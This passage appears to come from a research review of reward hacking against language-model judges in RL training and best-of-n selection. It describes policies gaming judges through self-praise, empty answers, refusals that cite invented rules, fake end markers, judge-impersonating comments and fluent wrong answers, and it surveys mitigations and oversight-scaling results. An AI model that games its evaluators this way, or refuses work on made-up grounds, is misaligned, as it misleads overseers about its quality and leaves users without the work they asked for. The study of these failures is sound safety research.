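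Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted such a bias to test whether a policy would learn to exploit it during training. A standard judge scored each answer, and a second judge added a bonus if the answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise, a blessing, certain words or a particular format. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter model, learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings. The researchers suspect that in the other two it produced the rewarded feature too rarely for training to reinforce it.

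Self-praise did the most damage to the skill the policy was supposed to learn. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the self-praising policy scored 23.7, compared with 31.7 before training and 33.3 after training without the planted bias. But on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which another language model compares answers, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 and the policy trained without the bias scored 8.5. The gap is small, but a developer who relied on Arena-Hard would have picked the self-praising policy.

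### Answers with nothing in them

The crudest exploits contain no answer at all. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) describes earlier studies, beginning in 2025, in which judges accepted a single punctuation mark, or a stock phrase that would normally introduce a solution, as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. Lyu and colleagues gave the judges they tested the correct answer for comparison, but one still accepted a lone punctuation mark on 63% of 471 problems. Another accepted each of the 14 kinds of empty answer on at most 0.4% of problems.

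A weakness like this affects training only if the policy happens to produce the string. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculate a string's "exposure", the number of rewards that it can be expected to earn in one training step:

number of outputs × share of outputs that are the string × share of those that the judge accepts.

With 256 outputs per step, a string that the policy writes 2% of the time and the judge accepts 60% of the time earns about three rewards. A string that the policy writes 0.5% of the time and the judge accepts 90% of the time earns about one. The policy should therefore exploit the more common string first, even though the judge accepts it less often. In the main experiment, the first string that the policy exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs where exploitation occurred, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 of them.

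Judges' accuracy on the policy's normal answers poorly predicted which judges would be exploited. One judge assessed 98% of those answers correctly, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Another assessed 93% correctly and was exploited in only one of three runs, because it accepted the empty answers less often.

To produce these results, Lyu and colleagues had to mix the empty answers into the policy's earlier training data. Without that step, the policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, wrote one of the empty answers only 19 times in about 175,000 attempts, and it learned no exploit in 300 steps of training. The results therefore predict which known weakness a policy will exploit first, but they don't show that policies often find empty answers by themselves.

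### Training policies on imitations of a stronger judge

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a judge that reasons before giving a score is harder to hack on open-ended requests with no answer key, such as essays and advice. It follows the method of Gao and colleagues. The "gold-standard" judge, which smaller judges learn to imitate, is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, so the "gold" scores are still a stronger model's opinions.

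The experiment had four stages:

1. The gold judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9.
2. The researchers trained Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, to predict those scores. Non-reasoning judges produced only a number. Reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate scores.
3. Three policies, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, trained for up to 1,200 steps on the approval of one small judge at a time.
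4. The gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 new requests.

Training against the non-reasoning judges led to the familiar reward hacking. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge they trained on, while their scores from the gold judge rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but even the one with 14 billion parameters did not prevent it. Wang likewise saw slower hacking with stronger judges from one model family. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four strengths, and none of them prevented the fall.

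When models were trained against the larger reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Taken alone, these scores would suggest that reasoning had solved the problem.

A standard test of the judges would not have predicted the difference. The table shows how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on ordinary answers, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

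| Small judge | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' final gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's scoring criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement only | 86.0 | Low |

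The two 4B judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, but only the one that had copied the gold judge's reasoning produced policies with high gold scores. Longer reasoning also helped: a judge that wrote about 43 tokens before scoring was hacked more severely than one that wrote about 200, and judges that wrote nearly 1,000 gave the best results. The smallest judge, with 1.7 billion parameters, had also copied the reasoning, but its policies still lost gold score as training continued.

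### High scores for refusing the task

Liu and colleagues then read the successful policies' outputs. One request asked for at least 350 words on the habits a person should change to become successful. The policy, which had started as Llama-3.1-8B, refused, citing a nonexistent platform rule against writing this kind of text. It then produced a marker suggesting that the answer was over, an assessment praising the refusal, and an invented rule banning exactly this request. The researchers found the same pattern throughout the roughly 100 outputs they inspected.

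In its reasoning about this output, the gold judge treated the invented rule as real and so concluded that refusing was correct. It found no adversarial content and gave the output 9 out of 9, even though its instructions explicitly warned about answers crafted to win a high score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this pattern, but the judge still missed it.

The same policy also did well on Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 judged answers in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time. It scored 89.6% on creative writing, beating the baseline model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in about nine comparisons out of ten. It ranked above Gemini 2.5 there and just behind OpenAI's o3. It scored only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts, which include software and mathematics problems. Policies that started from the two Qwen models did not do as well, which the researchers attribute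 to differences between the starting models.

Another policy, trained on a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, did well on both parts, scoring 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. Its outputs restated the user's request with extra requirements that its own answer happened to meet. GPT-4.1 tended to take these as the user's real requirements and marked the other answer down for ignoring them. The outputs also contained false end markers and repeated self-praise.

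This exploit is crude enough that a person who asked for an essay and received a refusal would not be fooled, and reading a handful of outputs exposed the problem. Yet on benchmark score alone, a model with 8 billion parameters would have ranked among the best available at the time. Both of the large judges it fooled date from 2025, and newer ones may detect this pattern. But training a policy against a newer judge would search for that judge's weaknesses instead.

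### Checking one judge with another

Developers often train a policy on one model judge and evaluate it with a different, stronger one. This works when the two judges make different mistakes. The gold judge revealed that policies had hacked Liu and colleagues' non-reasoning judges because it didn't share the weaknesses the policies had found. But when both judges share a weakness, exploiting it raises both judges' approval, and the result looks exactly like real improvement.

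A small judge that learns to reason like the gold judge may also learn its mistakes, so a policy trained against the small judge would find tricks that work on both. Given what the high-scoring outputs contained, this could also explain the benefit of copied reasoning, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that detailed supervision matters. GPT-4.1 played no part in the training, but it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b, so it is not a fully independent check either.

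Even when a panel of strong judges comes from different companies, its verdict depends on what it is asked to assess. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions, using gpt-oss-120b to score each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then compared the trained model with the original. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without them.

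The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics went to things an answer should include, and under 9% to errors or other faults it should avoid. A model could therefore raise its score by adding material, some of it false. A second judge that uses the same rubric will also give little weight to these faults, however capable it is.

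### Fluent wrong answers

Mahmoud and colleagues also collected about 53,000 cases in which the training judge ruled that an answer met a criterion and all three panel judges disagreed. In 36% of cases, the criterion asked for several things and the answer supplied only some of them. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated. In the remaining 29%, the answer covered a related idea or the right topic, but not the specific point. A reader would have to compare the answer closely with the criterion to notice these mistakes. A weak judge made about seven times as many of them as a strong one, but in almost the same proportions.

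The panel's verdicts still come from models. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured fluent errors against gold labels on grade-school math problems. Qwen3-4B wrote several answers to each problem and judged them without seeing the solution. Zhou then trained it with DPO to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou switched off the model's extended reasoning, which kept its accuracy low and left many wrong answers that the judge could accept.

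After two rounds of training, the judge's approval had risen from 72% to 94%, while policy accuracy stayed at about 20%. In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of ones the judge accepted. Accuracy rose by three percentage points and the judge's overestimate did not grow, so the inflation came from rewarding the judge's approval rather than from the training method.

The new errors were not tricks aimed at one judge. They were shorter than the old ones on average, and they were neatly laid out but arithmetically wrong. Judges that had taken no part in the training accepted more of them too:

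| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the judge used in training | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

These judges come from three companies, which makes this stronger evidence of a shared weakness than the Arena-Hard result. On 117 problems, all three judges in the combined check rejected the model's answer before training and accepted a wrong one afterwards. Even when a unanimous verdict was required, 55% of the wrong answers were accepted, mainly because each judge had become so lenient. Judges with these error rates would all accept about 47% of the wrong answers even if their mistakes were independent. The actual figure was higher because they tended to make the same mistakes.

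The model's low accuracy exaggerates the effect on approval because it gives the judge more wrong answers to accept. When Zhou let the model reason at length, it started with 84% of its answers correct, and after training its approval exceeded its accuracy by only 9 percentage points, though the judge still accepted 54% of its wrong answers. When Zhou repeated the experiment with a Gemma model, approval was inflated in only three of five runs.

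Best-of-n sampling produced similar errors without any training. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems, and Zhou kept the one that the same model preferred when acting as judge. This raised the share that passed hidden tests to only 29%, from 27% when taking a single program. The gap between the judge's approval and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

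The mathematics judge could solve 93% of the problems itself, so a lack of ability probably doesn't explain why it missed the errors. Seeing a plausible answer first seems to have biased it towards that answer. It still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when Zhou told it to recompute the solution before deciding, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. This safeguard depends on having a short final answer to compare. GPT-4.1 was also told to write its own answer first when judging responses to Arena-Hard's hard prompts, and it still preferred those from Liu and colleagues' pairwise policy most of the time.

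### Hacking a judge by rewriting prompts

Prompt optimization can also lead to judge hacking. Wahi spent several months running systems that rewrote agents' prompts for contract analysis, legal compliance and code review. In each cycle, one language model diagnosed the agent's failures and another proposed changes to the agent's prompt. Each system kept a change only if the pass rate did not fall.

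In the compliance tests, the agent had to decide whether a contract clause broke a rule and explain why. A judge then compared the explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge gave a lot of weight to certain technical terms, and the optimizer found this without any hint. It rewrote the prompt so that every explanation began with a fixed passage full of those terms. The explanations' pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding faulty clauses did not change.

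This kind of explanation is harder to spot than an unfounded refusal because professional vocabulary is normal in a legal review. But the optimized prompt is in plain language, so a person can read it and see what the optimizer did, which is much harder with a change to a model's weights. The size of the jump is uncertain because the compliance tests had fewer than 20 cases each and Wahi reports single runs.

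Wahi also used an optimizer to improve a judge in a separate project, which rated software quality on a five-point scale. The judge's ratings exactly matched those of human experts for 80% of the 15 code directories used for tuning. With the same prompt, they matched the reference ratings for only 51.9% of the full set of 54. A model that Wahi had tuned to match the experts supplied 39 of those 54 reference ratings, so the second figure only partly measures agreement with people. Exact matching is also a strict standard, and the judge's average error on the full set was only 0.57 points. Still, the drop suggests that the tuning fitted the judge to the particular examples as well as to the experts' standards.

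In an early version of this project, the optimizer replaced the judge's entire scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge began to produce text that the software could not read, so the software filled in a default rating of 3 every time. Because human ratings tended to be close to 3, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system selected the broken prompt as the best one, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

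## What decides how far a judge is fooled, and what slows it?

Most of the frozen judges described so far accepted more wrong answers as training went on, but some got worse much faster than others. The cause could be the judge's own ability or the gap between its ability and the policy's. Wang tried to separate these explanations with a crossed design, training the same policies against different judges.

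The two policies had 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. Before RL, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge read a problem and a solution, without the reference answer, and replied "Yes" or "No" when asked if the final answer was correct. The reward rose with the probability the judge gave to "Yes". Wang tested 12 pairings of policy and judge, with two to four training runs for each.

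### What happened in the twelve pairings

Wang first measured how well each judge could tell the policy's right answers from its wrong ones. The measure, called AUC, is the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A judge that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has an AUC of 1.

Wang then fixed a score threshold at which the judge accepted 80% of the right answers, and tracked the false positive rate (FPR) at that threshold. The "fooled fraction" is

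(FPR − FPR₀) / (1 − FPR₀),

where FPR₀ is the rate before training. It is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than it did at the start, and 1 if it accepts all of them. Under the 3B Qwen judge, for example, the smaller policy's false positive rate rose from about 27% to 86%, which gives a fooled fraction of about 0.81. The average over steps 101 to 150 is the plateau. These are the results for the smaller policy:

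| Judge | AUC before training | Plateau | Acceptance, start → step 150 | Policy accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.885 | 0.37 | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen 3B | 0.844 | 0.82 | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama 8B | 0.842 | 0.67 | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.829 | 0.85 | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama 3B | 0.762 | 0.83 | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo 1B | 0.759 | 0.99 | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
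| Qwen 1.5B | 0.740 | 0.98 | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |

Judges that started with better discrimination generally ended up with a lower plateau. Over all 12 pairings, the correlation was −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Training against the weakest judges made the policy worse at solving the problems. By the end, the policy trained against the OLMo 1B judge had lost nearly all its ability to solve them, and the judge accepted everything it wrote.

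The accepted mistakes were ordinary. In one example, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these to get 31 instead of 41, and the 7B Qwen judge accepted the answer. Of 220 accepted answers sampled for close reading, 127 had a wrong setup, 54 had an arithmetic slip and 28 had a misread quantity.

Wang repeated the training with the gold label as the reward to check whether the training recipe, rather than the judge, had caused the failure to improve. The larger policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 percentage points, so using the judge's approval as the reward had held that policy back. The smaller policy gained only 2.2 points, which is too little to distinguish from zero. Its lack of progress under a judge is therefore little evidence about judges, although its losses under the weaker judges are still informative.

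Accuracy during training can also be misleading. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the answers the policy sampled during training became more accurate for a while. Wang examined four of these pairings and found that the policy had mostly become more consistent. Its random samples agreed more often with its most probable answer, but that answer was hardly more likely to be right than before.

### The gap account and the judge account

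According to what Wang calls the gap account, judge hacking depends on the judge's ability relative to the policy's. Kenton and colleagues took this view in 2026, writing that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. When they weakened their judge further by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words, the policy hacked it faster. But this change both lowered the judge's ability and widened the gap, so either could explain the faster hacking.

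Wang calculated the judge's lead over the policy as logit(AUC) − logit(policy accuracy), where logit(p) is log(p / (1 − p)). If the lead determines the pace, a policy should take longer to fool a judge with a larger lead. Wang chose two comparisons in advance, all with Qwen judges:

| Comparison | Policy | Judge | Judge's lead | Steps to a fooled fraction of 0.5 | Plateau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
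| A | 0.5B | 3B | 2.40 | 26 | 0.82 |
| A | 1.5B | 7B | 1.49 | 90 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.5B | 1.5B | 1.76 | 19 | 0.98 |
| B | 1.5B | 3B | 0.99 | 37 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the policy fooled the judge with the larger lead sooner and more thoroughly. The better judge did better even though it faced a stronger policy. Policy size had no consistent effect when the judge stayed the same. The larger policy took longer to reach a fooled fraction of 0.5 under the 3B judge but got there sooner under the 7B judge.

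These results are evidence against the simple view that the judge's lead over the policy decides how far it is fooled, but they don't establish that the judge alone matters. The lead is the judge's logit AUC minus a constant for each policy, so with only two policies, the lead and the judge's AUC mostly rise and fall together. The plateau's correlation with the lead was −0.30, weaker than its correlation with AUC, but 12 pairings are too few to show that the two correlations differ. Neither the lead nor AUC had a correlation with the speed of hacking that was clearly different from zero.

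The experiment also provides little evidence about the case that matters most for overseeing stronger models, where the judge is less able than the policy. Only one judge was smaller than its policy, a 0.6B model judging the 1.5B one, and it could solve almost as many of the problems (58.5% against 61%). Its plateau was 0.98, but the 1.5B comparison judge had already reached 0.97, so there was almost no room for a wider gap between judge and policy to raise the plateau.

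*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) offers a more flexible model of the gap. It treats oversight as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat the oversight. Each player has a general Elo rating, taken from a public chatbot leaderboard, and a separate rating for its skill at the game. Skill stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, rises linearly with general ability, then levels off. The usual Elo formula converts the difference between the two players' skill ratings into the Guard's chance of winning.

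In the straight part of these lines, the Guard's skill rises by m_G points for each point of general ability, and the Houdini's rises by m_H. The outcome depends on the gap in general ability alone only if m_G and m_H are equal. If m_H is zero, the outcome depends only on the Guard's general ability. Both of Wang's accounts are therefore special cases of the model.

Engels and colleagues found that how fast a player's skill rises with its general ability depends on the game. When models debated questions from TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the judge's skill rose with its general ability while the debaters' skill stayed flat, which is close to the judge account. In a game where the Houdini hid a backdoor in a computer program, the Guard's skill barely rose with general ability, while the Houdini's rose steeply. However, more capable models were just more likely to produce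 a working backdoor, and were no better at hiding one.

The group estimates that across a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, a chain of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one, would succeed 51.7% of the time in the debate game and at most 13.5% in the other three games. But these models were only prompted, not trained against the Guard. A policy trained for hundreds of steps to exploit one judge's mistakes may gain more from extra ability than a prompted debater does.

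### How much room the policy has to be wrong

The policy's accuracy matters for a simpler reason as well, because a judge can only accept wrong answers if the policy writes some. Zhou expresses this as an identity. If a is the policy's accuracy and FNR is the share of right answers that the judge rejects, then

approval − accuracy = (1 − a) × FPR − a × FNR.

The false positive rate cannot exceed 1, so approval can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − a. A policy that answers 20% of questions correctly can have up to 80 percentage points of undeserved approval, and one that answers 90% correctly can have no more than 10. Zhou compared this limit with the results of training models on their own approval:

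| Setting | Accuracy before training | Limit (points) | Approval minus accuracy after training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B model, little reasoning | 21% | 79 | 74 |
| GSM8K, 8B model, little reasoning | 32% | 68 | 62 |
| Harder GSM8K variant, 4B model, full reasoning | 84% | 16 | 9 |
| TruthfulQA, 4B model | 89% | 11 | −4 |

The gap between approval and accuracy is small in the third setting because the policy made few mistakes, even though the judge accepted over half of them. A hard benchmark does not necessarily produce a large gap. Qwen3-4B solved 64% of a set of difficult competition problems, and before any training, the approval rate for its answers was only about 9 points higher than its accuracy.

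### Can developers predict which loopholes a policy will find?

Lyu and colleagues predict which loophole the policy will exploit first from each string's exposure, which combines how often the policy produces the string with how often the judge accepts it. Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. A string had typically received between 234 and 804 rewards by then, so doubling its exposure roughly halved the wait. In the main experiment, the policy did not begin exploiting any string with fewer than about two expected rewards per step within 300 steps.

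The difficulty of the problems mattered too. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 21 runs on hard problems that started from policies seeded with the strings, and in none of the runs on easy ones. The training algorithm divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for that question. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share q of the outputs, an accepted output gets an advantage of

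√(7(1 − q) / 8q).

The advantage is about 1.9 when q is 0.2, as it was on hard problems, and about 0.7 when q is 0.64, as on easy problems. An empty answer that wins approval therefore influences training much more when the policy's honest attempts mostly fail.

In several runs, one loophole spread first, and then a string that the judge accepted more often replaced it. Once nearly every output in a group uses the same trick, that trick no longer scores above the group's average, so only something with a higher acceptance rate can spread.

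Lyu and colleagues started from 14 strings already known to fool judges, and a newer judge may be vulnerable to few of them. Qwen3.8-27B, a judge from 2026, accepted one of the strings on 1.5% of problems and the others on at most 0.4%. But Qwen3.6-35B, from the same year, accepted a single opening brace on 85% of problems.

Fluent mistakes are harder to list in advance, but the same reasoning applies to wrong answers as a group. Zhou's risk score multiplies the share of answers that are wrong by the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, both measured before training. It correctly ranked Zhou's settings by how much undeserved approval the policy gained. Across eight of Wang's pairings, the score's correlation with the plateau was 0.88, compared with 0.76 for AUC.

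Wang tested eight other measurements on those eight pairings to find a better predictor. The best one measured how steeply the chance of a correct answer rose with the judge's raw score, and its correlation with the plateau was 0.95. A measurement chosen as the best of eight will often look better than it is, so Wang recorded the prediction formula before training the smaller policy against three new judges. The chosen measurement ranked two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while plain AUC ranked all three correctly and had half the average error. This is weak evidence for AUC, since a random ranking of three judges has a one in six chance of being correct.

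*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) found a similar general link. The more accurate a monitor was on validation data, the less the policy hacked its reward later. But real monitors did worse than simulated ones that made random errors, even when the simulated monitors were no more accurate. A policy cannot learn to exploit a random error because the error won't recur when the policy repeats the same trick. A judge's accuracy before training measures how many mistakes it makes, but not how many of them a policy can reproduce and exploit.

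### Larger judges

In each of the three model families Wang tested, policies fooled the larger judge less. The plateau fell most, by 0.44, between the Qwen judges with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The other increases in size lowered it by about 0.15, and the interval for the OLMo family just reached zero. Wang also notes that an unpublished study of creative writing by Raychev and colleagues (2025) found that judge size was the most decisive factor, even when the judge was much larger than the policy.

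Across model families, however, size is a poor predictor of how far a judge is fooled. The plateaus for the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.37 to 0.85, and OLMo 7B did slightly worse than Qwen 3B. Even the best judge in the study, Qwen 7B, ended up accepting about half of all wrong answers, compared with 16% to 22% at the start. These judges gave one-word verdicts. Having a judge reason first may change which exploits succeed, as Liu and colleagues found.

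### Repeated votes and different questions

Asking the same judge several times removes some of the randomness from its verdict. Suppose a judge has a 60% chance of accepting a particular wrong answer. A single vote gives that answer a reward of either 1 or 0. Averaging many votes reliably gives it a reward close to 0.6, which is also the average reward from single votes. Taking the majority of many votes is worse than using one vote, because the wrong answer then wins almost every time.

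Averaging repeated votes from the same model offers little protection against text that misleads that model every time. Kenton and colleagues averaged eight votes per solution, but without a critic, their policy still learned to hack the judge by inserting comments that impersonated it. These comments appeared in almost all the policy's outputs by 60% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

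The group also tried changing what the judge saw. When the judge compared two solutions side by side, the policy hacked it even faster, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. Requiring numbered steps of limited length didn't help either. Accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly, possibly because the policy also had to satisfy the format.

### Ensembles of judges

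A panel of different models should do better than repeated votes if its members make different mistakes. Wang found some evidence that they do. A 3-billion-parameter Llama judge was hardly more likely than usual to accept the wrong answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge, but it accepted more of those that had fooled the stronger Qwen judges, with fooled fractions of 0.07 to 0.36.

These policies had trained against one judge at a time. Zhou instead trained a policy against a panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, rewarding an answer only if all three accepted it. The share of wrong answers that the whole panel accepted rose from 41% to 73%, but the policy became no more accurate. A larger Qwen judge not used in training accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%. Training against the panel had rewarded errors that convince many kinds of model.

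Zhou explains this with a simple model in which every judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. Changing the voting rule does not solve the problem. Under any rule where an extra vote to accept never leads to a rejection, making a wrong answer look more plausible never makes it less likely to be accepted. A panel needs at least one member that checks answers by something other than how plausible they look.

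### KL penalties and early stopping

If the policy's quality rises before it falls, stopping training at the peak would preserve the gain. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty has much the same effect as stopping early, but no penalty strength that Liu and colleagues tried kept their non-reasoning judges from being fooled.

A KL divergence that is safe for one pairing of policy and judge may also be unsafe for another. Wang's smaller policy reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 under the 3B judge at a KL divergence between 5.0 and 7.3. The larger policy under the 7B judge reached that fraction between 13.5 and 15.8 in the two runs where Wang measured it. A limit of 10 would have stopped the larger policy before it reached 0.3, but let the smaller one go well past it.

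Early stopping requires knowing when to stop. Because the reward keeps rising after accuracy has peaked, a developer without gold labels cannot identify the best checkpoint, as Kenton and colleagues point out. A small set of labelled questions would help if they resemble the unlabelled ones. But where training for the judge's approval never improves the policy much, as in Wang's experiment, early stopping can at best prevent damage.

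### Cautious versions of best-of-n

Best-of-n has its own version of early stopping, which is to choose a smaller n. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved how the choice matters. With rewards between 0 and 1 and constants left out, the expected shortfall compared with a good policy is at most

C × log(1/ε) / n + √(n × ε²).

Here ε² is the scorer's mean squared error on the model's ordinary outputs, and C is larger when the model rarely writes good answers. As n grows, the first term shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second term grows because the sample is also more likely to contain an answer that the scorer badly overrates. Huang and colleagues also constructed cases in which this damage occurs.

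For example, suppose a model writes a certain worthless answer once in 10,000 attempts and the scorer gives it full marks. The answer adds only 0.0001 to the scorer's mean squared error, so an ordinary test would probably miss it. The answer would appear in about 0.1% of best-of-10 runs, but in 63% of best-of-10,000 runs. Whenever it appeared, best-of-n would return it if no other answer scored as high.

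Their alternative, called inference-time pessimism, limits how much a high score can count. It aims to select each output with a probability proportional to

(model's own probability) × max(0, (score − λ) / β),

where β sets the degree of caution and the procedure calculates λ so that the probabilities add up to 1. No output can become more than roughly 1/β times as likely as it was originally. With β = 0.1, the worthless answer would come out about once in 1,000 attempts at most, however many samples the procedure drew. A KL penalty corresponds to a weight of e^(score/β) instead. At the same β, that weight is about 22,000 times larger for an answer that scores 1 than for one that scores 0, so rare overrated answers can still dominate.

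In tests on GSM8K with an off-the-shelf reward model, best-of-n first improved the accuracy of several language models and then reduced it as n grew, while accuracy under the pessimistic method levelled off. The pessimistic method still requires choosing β, and the best value depends on the scorer's error, which a developer may not know. Huang and colleagues also proved that no way of selecting outputs can fully overcome a poor scorer.

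Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare best-of-n to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. They prove that, under certain assumptions, true quality can change direction at most once as n increases. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If it rises and then falls, a single value of n gives the highest true quality.

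One of their remedies is soft best-of-n, which picks an output at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). The developer chooses λ. Zero gives a random output, and a very large value gives ordinary best-of-n. With scores of 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2 and λ = 5, the procedure picks the top output 63% of the time and the runner-up 23% of the time. If the top output is a fluent mistake, the procedure can still pick a correct runner-up.

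Another variant, Best-of-Poisson, draws a random number of samples each time, and its only setting is the average number. An algorithm called HedgeTune finds the best setting for any of these methods, using a set of outputs that have both the judge's scores and true scores. In a constructed test, although the scorer was wrong about only the top 5% of 60,000 outputs, a well-chosen λ gave about 10% higher true quality than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50.

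Khalaf and colleagues need true scores only once, for calibration. They suggest that a more powerful judge could supply them, but the calibration would then not correct any mistakes that both judges share. The calibration also depends on the same setting of λ suiting future questions. When a scorer is consistently wrong, the best setting is zero, which means ignoring the scorer.

### Patching and retraining the judge

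Another option is to label the policy's latest outputs and retrain the judge on the ones it got wrong. Lyu and colleagues tested a simplified version of this by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one known string. In two runs, they blocked the string that the judge accepted most often, but the policy had exploited a different string in the original runs and did so again. In the other two, they blocked the string that the policy had exploited. The policy switched to another, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than in the original runs.

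Training a judge to be more accurate can even open loopholes. In that study, the more accurate judge was a fine-tuned version of the other, yet policies exploited it more often. Its developers had trained it to check mathematical answers, but it accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

Training aimed at a specific weakness can work better. Wang describes a 2025 experiment, *AdvJudge-Zero*, in which researchers searched for short strings that changed a judge's verdict and then trained the judge to resist them. Policies trained against the resulting judge no longer produced sudden jumps in false positives. Fluent mistakes are harder to train against because someone has to find the error in each answer before the judge can learn from it. If the people labeling the answers missed the same errors as the judge, retraining on their labels would teach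 it to keep accepting them.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou's safeguard has the judge write its own answer first, rather than adding more judging. If that answer is independent and the judge accepts only an exact match, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake itself. Its false positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate, which was 7% for the 4B judge on GSM8K. When Zhou only told the same judge to recompute the solution, its false positive rate was about ten times that limit, so it cannot have been working independently.

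This check also worked when Zhou used a strict version of it as the training reward. The judge solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer, and after two rounds of training it had accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. The policy didn't become more accurate, but it didn't learn to mislead the judge either. In a similar test with a Gemma policy and a Qwen judge, the judge's approval rate stayed equal to the policy's accuracy.

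Having a judge write its own solution first helps only if the judge can do the task. When Zhou used best-of-16 to select computer programs, an 8B judge's approval rate exceeded the true pass rate by 38 percentage points, and writing its own solution first cut that gap to 23. For a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

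## Does training on approval mislead human judges too?

People would spot the crudest tricks that fool model judges, but they may miss fluently written mistakes. A 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, which took about 150 hours of human judging, is the main test of whether training on approval makes such mistakes more convincing to people. Other researchers have since found serious faults in part of the study.

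### The tasks, rewards and judges

Wen and colleagues trained two language models, each with 7 billion parameters. One, based on Llama 2, answered two-choice questions about QuALITY passages and argued for its answer. The other, based on DeepSeek-Coder, wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic programming. The team first trained both models to imitate examples, then trained them with reinforcement learning.

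Automatic rewards stood in for human approval during training, in three settings:

- *Reading, task-specific reward.* A reward model learned to predict people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY questions, which Khan and colleagues had collected.
- *Reading, general reward.* A reward model learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts.
- *Programming.* A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, and 0 otherwise. APPS has about 34 tests per problem.

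The programming reward was modeled on what people did in a pilot study, where they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Its correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between different people's verdicts.

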